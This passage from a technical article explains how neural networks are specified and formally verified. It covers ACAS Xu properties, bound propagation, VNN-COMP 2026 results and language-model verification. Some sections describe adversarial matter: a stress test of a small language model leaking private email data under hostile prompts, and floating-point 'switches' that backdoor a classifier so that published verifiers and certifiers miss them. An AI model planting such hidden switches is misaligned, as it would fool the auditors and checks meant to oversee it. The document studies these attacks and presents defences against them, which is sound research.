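| "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | At least one other score is lower | The network advises some turn |

The verifier proved this for all 42 networks the researchers tested it on. They left out the three networks that handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remained before the loss of vertical separation.

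The formula covers far fewer cases than the sentence. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so in every covered case they are less than a second from meeting. The proof does not cover the advisory ten seconds earlier, when there is more time to turn. The heading condition also covers only one side of head-on. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12, but the formula excludes it.

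Engineers think in feet and radians, but the networks use rescaled numbers. Property 1 sets a limit of 1,500 on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes rescaling the scores by subtracting about 7.52 and then dividing by about 373.95, so the limit becomes about 3.99 in the network's units. An engineer would struggle to judge whether 3.99 is right, and an error in the rescaling would shift the property without warning. Researchers call this mismatch between meaningful quantities and the network's numbers the *embedding gap*.

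### Languages for specifications

Most verifiers read specifications in a format called VNN-LIB, alongside a separate file that contains the network. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. For the claim that y is at most 1, the file would contain these lines after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
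  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line negates the claim, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means the claim holds. The author has to write this negation by hand. If the last line were `(<= Y[0] 1.0)`, the verifier would return a harmless input such as (0.9, 0.2), which a careless reader might take for a counterexample.

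The example uses version 2.0, which Roy, Antony and colleagues set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (May 2026). Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single file, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. Version 1.0 also had no formally defined syntax, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues found that the one-line formula for local robustness took a couple of thousand lines to write out for a small image classifier.

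Version 2.0 can describe several networks or several copies of one. Each specification must also state the type of number. The type "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, although computers round. Version 2.0 also lets a specification mention hidden activations. For the two-neuron network, a specification could state that h1 and h2 are never both above 0. Proving this would establish a fact about the inside of the network, which none of the kinds in the first table can do.

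VNN-LIB still describes only the search for a single input that violates a property. It cannot express a property such as "for every output there is an input that produces it", which Bollig writes in a richer logic.

CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, lets users write specifications in a higher-level language, refer to whole datasets, and feed one network's output into another. It translates these specifications for nine verification tools. If a specification includes the rescaling of inputs, CAISAR adds those steps to the network file, so an engineer can state the ACAS Xu properties in feet. The added steps made the problems harder for some verifiers, and one reported counterexamples to three properties that hold. Current tools cannot prove or disprove every property that CAISAR can express. When Alberti and colleagues specified that two networks' outputs differ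 by at most 0.125, every verifier they tried ran out of time.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, connect a network's specification to the safety of the system around it. Their example is a network that steers a car in a crosswind along a road 6 metres wide. Its inputs are the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre, x and y. The specification is

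for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

Few people could tell from this formula whether the car is safe, so Daggitt and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The proof assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and that the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A reader can judge these assumptions without knowing anything about networks. Vehicle translates the specification for training, verifiers and the proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this so that users can choose their proof assistant.

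### Concepts without a formula

The car and the aircraft have inputs with known physical meanings, but a pixel has no fixed meaning. To specify that a vehicle brakes for every image of a pedestrian, someone would have to define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, in any pose, clothing or light. Anyone who could write that definition could use it to detect pedestrians without the network.

For a language model, "never helps with a crime" is even harder to specify. The same instructions for opening a lock, token for token, can help a burglar or someone who has lost a key. Whether they help with a crime depends on facts outside the text, so even a perfect description of the text would not capture the property.

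Researchers therefore verify something else that they can define, and each substitute has its own gap.

The most common specification is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a known image don't change how the network classifies it. A person only has to label the image, without formally defining what a pedestrian is, for example. But Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that regions around the training images of handwritten digits covered 0% of the test images. The verified region around a training image has to stop before it reaches an image that fools the network, and a test image can lie farther away than that, even from its nearest training image.

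Geng and colleagues defined the set X by neuron activations instead of distance. They recorded which neurons were on and which were off for most training images of a digit, and specified that every input with this pattern gets that digit's label. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. Because X depends on the network's own neurons, a proof shows that the pattern guarantees the label, but not that the label is correct. The loosest pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and also 20 images of other digits. Proving that every image with this pattern gets the label 0 would therefore prove that the network mislabels those 20.

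**Generated scenes.** In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator to cover changes that pixel noise misses, such as lighting and skid marks on a runway. The generator turns an aircraft's position, heading and two extra numbers into a small runway image. They connected it to the network that steers the aircraft, so the combined network has four inputs, each with a simple range, instead of 128 pixels. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

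The specification does not cover real images that the generator cannot make. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make, but those training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise treats generators as a stand-in, because there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may receive.

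**A grammar of prompts.** In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a graph of concepts or questions and a set of sentence templates to describe a family of prompts. Their program draws prompts at random from the family, checks the model's answers, and computes a range for the probability of a good answer. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one family of hostile prompts.

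This is a statistical guarantee about a chosen distribution of prompts, not a proof for every prompt. If a model answered all of 368 sampled prompts safely, the 95% confidence interval would put the probability of a safe answer at 99% or higher. An attacker, however, searches for prompts that fail rather than sampling at random. Chaudhary and colleagues reply that isolated failures are inevitable with so many possible inputs, so a probability is the strongest realistic guarantee. The choice of distribution is therefore as important as the result.

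**A second network as judge.** Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train another network, g, to recognise stop signs. The specification for the driving network f is then

for all images x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can work with this, since both networks are mathematical functions. But if g misses a stop sign, the specification requires nothing of f. If g detects a sign that isn't there, f has to brake for no reason or fail the specification. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. Even then, a proof about f depends on untested behaviour of g.

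### How a specification goes wrong while its proof stands

**The set of inputs may be too narrow.** Property 3 and the regions around digits are examples. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) measures this as coverage, the share of relevant inputs that meet the input conditions of at least one specification. In the worst case the set is empty, perhaps because a rescaling error has put a lower limit above an upper one. Every property then holds, because no input can violate it. A simple check is to delete the line about the output and run the verifier again, which should find an input unless the set is empty.

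**A constant output may satisfy the property.** A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust and fair. A network that scores every advisory 0 satisfies Property 1, and one that always advises a strong right turn satisfies Property 3. *AutoSpec* (2024) gives the extreme case of a specification with an unlimited output range, which any network satisfies. Adding a property that requires a different answer for other inputs rules out constant networks. For example, Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" for certain intruders at least 12,000 feet away, so no network with a constant output can satisfy both Property 3 and Property 6.

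A formal property may differ from what its author intended. Suppose a hiring network rejects every applicant under 170 centimetres. It satisfies the fairness formula for sex, because changing only the recorded sex never changes the answer, yet it rejects most women and far fewer men. The formula rules out only direct use of the recorded sex, and the employer probably wanted to rule out indirect effects like this one too.

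A property can also be too strict. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because they are built to favour the previous advisory, even when that was a turn. When Property 8 failed, the counterexample revealed a disagreement with the original lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network. When a counterexample is found, researchers then have to decide whether the network or the specification is at fault. A proof doesn't prompt that review, so errors that make a property too easy to satisfy tend to go unnoticed for longer.

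### Language models as authors, and tests of their work

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on writing specifications for 164 small programming problems. The intended behaviour of such programs is much easier to define than that of an image classifier. To succeed, a specification had to compile, accept every correct input-output pair in a large test set, and reject ten wrong pairs produced by deliberately altered programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded on the most problems, 46 (28%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the fewest, 2 (1%). The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

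The 28% also understates the quality of Gemini's specifications. A specification counted as accepting a pair only if Gemini could prove that it did, and a proof could have failed because the specification was bad or because Gemini was a weak prover. On specifications that experts had written and reviewed by hand, Gemini found all the required proofs for only 50 of the 164 problems (30%). Gemini's own specifications therefore scored almost as well as the experts', even though 22% of Gemini's did not compile.

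The test for overly permissive specifications was weaker. A language model first assessed whether a specification accepted a wrong pair, and attempted a proof only if its answer was yes. This stage eliminated none of the specifications that had passed the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications which accept every correct pair are usually precise too, but a model that failed to detect accepted wrong pairs would produce the same result.

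An engineer specifying a network can use a much simpler version of the same approach. The engineer lists inputs with acceptable and unacceptable outputs, then checks that the formula allows the acceptable outputs and forbids the unacceptable ones. For Property 3, one unacceptable case might be an intruder 5,000 feet ahead, flying straight at the aircraft, with the advisory "clear of conflict". The formula allows this case because 5,000 feet is outside its range, so the engineer finds the gap before running a verifier.

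## Proving that a network meets its specification

A verifier has to determine whether a specification holds for every input it covers, and there are usually too many inputs to test one by one. Most verifiers therefore use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every activation those inputs can produce. The results depend heavily on how much wider these ranges are than the true ones.

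### One property, three calculations

A specification for the example network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), could require that y is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

The fastest calculation uses plain intervals. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1. Each neuron is therefore at most 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the property holds, because it adds the largest values of the two neurons, although no input produces both at once.

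A better calculation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. ReLU has a bend in it, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −1 and 1, that line is 0.5z + 0.5, which touches ReLU(z) at both ends. Using the line for both neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.5 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the property is proved.

Splitting the inputs by the sign of x1 − x2 also gives a bound of 1. In each case at most one neuron is active, so the network is linear and needs no approximation.

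Some properties need lines and cases together. One is the claim that the output never exceeds 2 in the version of the network with a third neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), and an outgoing weight of 200:

- Intervals give at most 1 + 1 + 200 × 0.01 = 4.
- The upper line for the third neuron is 0.005(x1 + x2), so that neuron adds at most x1 + x2 to the output. The other two add at most 1, for a total of at most 3.
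- In the case where x1 is at least x2, the first two neurons add exactly x1 − x2. The total is at most (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. The other case gives 2·x2.

One split closes the gap. Splitting could not prove the false claim that this network's output is at most 1, and the search would instead end at the counterexample (1, 1).

### Bounds and branching in large networks

In general, the input z of a neuron ranges from some l below 0 to some u above 0, and the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. CROWN, the method behind the most successful verifiers, works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, written in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*,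 point out that this preserves the dependencies between variables across all layers, whereas intervals lose them at every step.

The slope λ of the lower line is a free choice, and a refinement called α-CROWN tunes it separately for each neuron. For example, suppose we want to prove that y is never negative in the three-neuron network y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). The inputs are never negative, so the last two neurons pass on x1 and x2 unchanged, and the lower line for the first gives y ≥ (2λ − 1)(x1 − x2). A slope of 0.5 proves that y is at least 0, while a slope of 0 or 1 proves only that y is at least −1.

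If the best lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, as in the example, using a method called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes splitting the set of inputs into smaller pieces, or splitting on a neuron whose input can have either sign, with each sign treated as a separate case. The verifier then computes new bounds for each piece and stops when it has proved the specification for every piece or found a counterexample.

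Splitting on a neuron's sign does not automatically tighten the bounds, because the backward calculation does not use the new condition. β-CROWN adds the condition to the calculation, multiplied by a number β. Suppose a case covers only inputs with x1 ≥ x2, and the verifier needs an upper bound on x2 − x1. Over the whole square of inputs, the maximum is 1. When x1 ≥ x2 and β is positive, β(x1 − x2) is never negative, so any upper bound on x2 − x1 + β(x1 − x2) is also an upper bound on x2 − x1. With β = 1 the sum is 0, so x2 − x1 is at most 0. The verifier tunes β along with the slopes, and a GPU can do this for thousands of cases at once.

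An older approach hands the whole problem to an exact solver. In mixed-integer programming, each neuron h = ReLU(z) gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. Everything except the switches is linear, so a standard solver can search over the switch settings. Reluplex, the verifier first used on the ACAS Xu networks, instead extends the simplex method for linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits into two cases only when a neuron needs repair too often.

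### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron whose input can take either sign doubles the number of possible cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex paper proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method of finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no method can be fast in every case.

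The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", holds. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause can add up the failures. Fractional inputs could make all these neurons output 0 without solving the puzzle, so further neurons detect any input strictly between 0 and 1. An input that triggers neither kind of neuron is a solution, so a verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can decide whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution.

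The worst-case difficulty of verification is a poor guide to its typical difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One benchmark consists of 100 random puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all 100, with an average limit of 100 seconds per puzzle. Bounds usually rule out many cases at once, so the search visits only a tiny fraction of them. But nobody can tell from a network's size how long a particular proof will take.

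### What a verdict is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove or disprove every property given enough time. CROWN without branching is sound but incomplete, so it may return "unknown". The network may still satisfy the property in that case, as it did when the interval bound of 2 failed to prove a true property. A complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves the property undecided.

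A counterexample also requires less trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it and see whether the output violates the property. When a verifier reports that the property holds, the user usually has to trust the verifier's code, since most tools output only a verdict. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

For now, the contest counts "proved" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. (Most of the total, 955 cases, came from one new tool with a late bug in how it wrote its counterexamples.)

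The scoring can also reward unsound answers. SobolBox declares a property proved when an extensive search finds no violations. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but they still earned points. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties proved, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed properties with easy counterexamples, so a false "proved" would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its report is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

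### Randomized smoothing

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the classifier instead of analysing it. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network *f* on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, *g*. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and *f* gives the winning answer with probability at least p, then *g* gives the same answer for every input within the distance

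R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and p is above 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019. The reason is that moving the input by a distance r only shifts the cloud of noise. Such a shift can lower the winner's probability from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the user estimates it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "stop sign". Then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this R covers a change of up to 5/255 in every value at once. If the network gives 100,000 copies that same label, R rises only to 1.91.

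Unlike a proof, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. It also applies only to *g*, so it gives no assurance about *f*. It covers every input within the radius, unlike the sampled guarantees for language model prompts. Because the method treats the network as a black box, it works on networks of any size. However, every prediction takes many runs, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate. The method also doesn't help with properties such as "y is at most 1", which concern the network itself over a large set of inputs.

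### Where the tools stood in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions, each a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounding and branching methods above, solved 3,164 of them (94%). These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
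| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall 94% overstates how well the tools perform, because almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few cases to consider even in a network of 138 million parameters. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but attention multiplies activations together, and straight-line bounds fit products less tightly than they fit ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes properties that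 simple bounds could prove. On the traffic signs, all 36 solved questions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any network robust.

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 questions within the two-minute limit, many in about two seconds. A new benchmark tests whether these networks are monotone in certain inputs. Of the five tools entered, four found a violation in all 50 cases and the fifth found violations in 47.

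The contest also had a deliberately simple entry, which looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with bounds alone. It proved 120 of the 121 true properties of a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 for ACAS Xu. A user with an unfamiliar network can therefore reasonably try bounds first and add branching only if bounds alone don't prove the property.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 questions without a wrong answer. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, so a language model can evidently assemble a competitive verifier from published methods. No contest tests every line of such code, which adds to the case for proofs that a separate program can check.

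### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Bound propagation needs much more memory than running the network, because the verifier stores tables of coefficients that link each layer to the output. Standard tools keep all of this data on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split it between two GPUs.

The first technique splits each layer's calculation between the GPUs. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the GPUs would have had to exchange data constantly to compute tight bounds for the intermediate neurons, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for those neurons instead. The resulting bounds were still sound, but for a network with six layers of 256 neurons they were looser by more than 700, which makes them useless in practice.

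The second technique splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, and the GPUs assemble each layer's full matrix just before using it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. The verifier keeps a separate set of tuned slopes for every case it is working on. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, and sharing the weights slightly increased total memory use. Splitting the slopes between GPUs is the obvious next step, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave to future work.

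### Training a network to be verifiable

How easily a verifier can prove a property of a network depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. The two-neuron and three-neuron networks both compute |x1 − x2|, but plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on the first network's output and 3 on the second's. Developers can therefore train a network towards weights that make its output easy to bound.

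In certified training, each step computes bounds on the network's scores for a small region around every training example. The loss combines the ordinary error on the example with a penalty for the worst scores the bounds allow. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the competition and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of them. The third column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change to the image within the perturbation limit alters the answer.

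| Images and largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | No verdict in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Making a network robust to a change of 2/255, which people can hardly see, therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and making it robust to 8/255 lowers accuracy by almost 40. Few developers would accept the larger loss in a product, though the smaller one might be justified in a narrow safety component.

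The wider network looks less robust than the standard one, but this is uncertain because some checks timed out. If every image whose check timed out were robust, the wider network's share of robust images would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Ladner and colleagues included 60 of the harder questions about the six networks in the contest, and the best tool solved 38 of them.

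### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers use floating point, which rounds each number to a fixed number of significant digits. In the competition, this rounding matters when a counterexample lies on the edge of a property, because the same input may violate the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output misses a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to reject another tool's proof.

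Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In the common 32-bit format, float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1, as does 64-bit arithmetic in either order. GPUs order operations for speed, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs processed together.

An attacker can build a hidden switch into a network from a floating-point sum whose result depends on precision or the order of addition. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that floating-point error can defeat verified networks, but their attack requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity removed that requirement in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They added switches to a classifier of handwritten digits so that it works or gives wrong answers depending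 on the precision or the order of addition. One of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when the same GPU processed ten at once.

They then ran eight published verifiers on the manipulated networks. All eight missed the switch that reacts to precision and the most difficult switch based on order. They all caught the easiest, because its bad output lay within the bounds they computed. The difficult switch never went off in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so missing it is a gap in the guarantee that did not lead to a bad output in those tests. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the result would still describe the ideal network. A verifier would have to model the precision, rounding and order of operations of the machine in use, which is feasible only if these are known and do not vary.

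*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters for normally trained networks. Murray tested a certifier that calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the top score and any other can shrink as the input moves. If the gap exceeds that rate times the permitted distance, the answer cannot change. The certifier's code had been proved correct, but only for exact real-number arithmetic. On three image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people care about, a search for images that contradicted the certificates found none.

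He then altered the weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect afterwards. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but float32 stores numbers of that size only to the nearest 0.0625, so the small differences that decide the answer get lost. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. After the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of its certificates were false.

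The danger is therefore greatest when the person who wants the certificate does not control the weights, as when an auditor checks a supplier's model. Murray's fix for this type of certifier computes how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires that much extra margin. The check rejected every certificate he had shown to be false and, except on CIFAR-10, few valid ones. It took milliseconds per image. It assumes standard rounding, but does not depend on a particular trained network or an honest supplier.

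### Small networks certified in the arithmetic they use

Another approach is to build networks in which rounding never happens. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language descriptions, with no training. The tasks included checking card numbers, finding shortest paths and working out the day of the week. The researchers certified that 12 of the 15 networks, when run in float32, are exactly right on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by one day. Of the other three, a tax calculator is provably within $1.90 of the right amount, and two perform tasks that have noisy inputs and no exactly right answer.

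Float32 stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each neuron's sum add up to at most 2²⁴, then no partial sum needs rounding. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, and the float32 network gives the same outputs as the ideal one. The same holds for short binary fractions such as 3/8, once they are written as whole numbers of a common unit, such as eighths. In the example network, inputs in steps of 1/256 easily meet the condition. There are only 66,049 such input pairs, so running the network on all of them would prove that y is at most 1 on those inputs.

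For larger domains, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the structure of each network. The card-number network reads 16 digits, so it has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but after each digit its hidden sums can be in only a few states, 145 in all. Checking those states took a tenth of a second. The certificates also show where a network stops working. The shortest-path network is right up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it. On a path with steps of length 5, it first failed at step 820, as this limit predicts.

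The certificates catch some errors that testing would have missed. When the researchers changed single weights, 567 of the changes broke a network, and testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts at 30 new tasks were certifiably exact in 25 cases. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar amount tested.

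None of this helps much with an ordinary trained network. Training produces weights such as the 0.33 in Bollig's opaque example, which float32 stores as 11,072,963 divided by 2²⁵. In units of 2⁻²⁵, multiplying that weight by an input of 2 gives more than 2²⁴, so the condition fails. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fallback, which bounds the rounding error layer by layer, applies in principle to any weights. But the rest of the certificate requires either a domain small enough to enumerate or a design that keeps the number of reachable states tiny, and training provides neither. It also requires an exact rule to compare the network with. The researchers concede that where such a rule exists, an ordinary program is usually simpler than a network.

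## What can be verified about large language models

The networks certified exactly in the previous section check card numbers and find shortest paths, which are tasks with a precise rule for the right answer. A large language model has billions of trained weights, accepts any text and picks its words partly at random. Nobody has proved that such a model will never reveal a private address, whatever the prompt.

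Large language models are hard to verify for several reasons: the number of possible prompts, bounds that become loose through attention and many layers, the worst-case difficulty of the problem, random outputs, the use of outside tools, and the lack of a formula for most of the properties people want. Addressing one of these seldom helps with the others.

### The number of prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with access only to the model's answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt. At a billion prompts a second, that would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

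A verifier that can read the weights avoids this, because one calculation of bounds covers many inputs. It needs a set of prompts with a compact description, such as every sentence that results from replacing words in a given sentence with synonyms. A language model first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. For each word, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, then propagates these boxes through the network. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, a single pass covers about 10¹⁹ sentences.

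The boxes also contain vectors that don't correspond to any word. The proof has to hold for those too, so it can fail even if the classifier withstands every real substitution. According to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), interval proofs of this kind work well only for up to two substituted words.

Training can make such proofs easier. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a training penalty that keeps both the slope and the curvature of the output small. For a function of one variable, moving the input by d changes the output by at most s·d + ½·m·d², where s is the slope at the starting point and m is a limit on the curvature. Small values of s and m therefore limit how much a substitution can change the output. The penalty improved certified robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly with a proof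 of robustness, by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

### Bounds through attention and many layers

Straight-line bounds fit the products in attention badly, because a changed word can alter both the query and the key. If an entry q of the query and the matching entry k of the key each lie between −1 and 1, two planes that never fall below the product qk are

q − k + 1 and k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The left-hand plane gives 3 there, while the right-hand plane gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two planes' values are swapped. The usual method always uses the same plane, so it is far off in one of these corners.

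In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two planes. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a verifier can express the better plane with a ReLU and then tune the ReLU's bounding lines as it would in an ordinary network. They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. In each task, they measured how far one word's embedding could move before the proof failed. For six layers, the largest certified distance was up to 3.6 times that of the older method. On one of the two datasets, the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

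Liu and colleagues concede that the region around a word's embedding may contain few other meaningful words. If so, a correct proof can still cover hardly any of the substitutions an attacker could make.

Attention also turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If two scores can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, bounding the numerator and the denominator separately puts each weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although the true range is 0.27 to 0.73 and a weight can't exceed 1. Standard linear bounds are tighter than this but still lose a lot of precision. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact range of the weighted average for given score ranges, using the fact that the extremes occur when every score is at one of its limits. On a two-class handwritten-digit task with 16 tokens per image, it raised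 the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3% to 77.8%.

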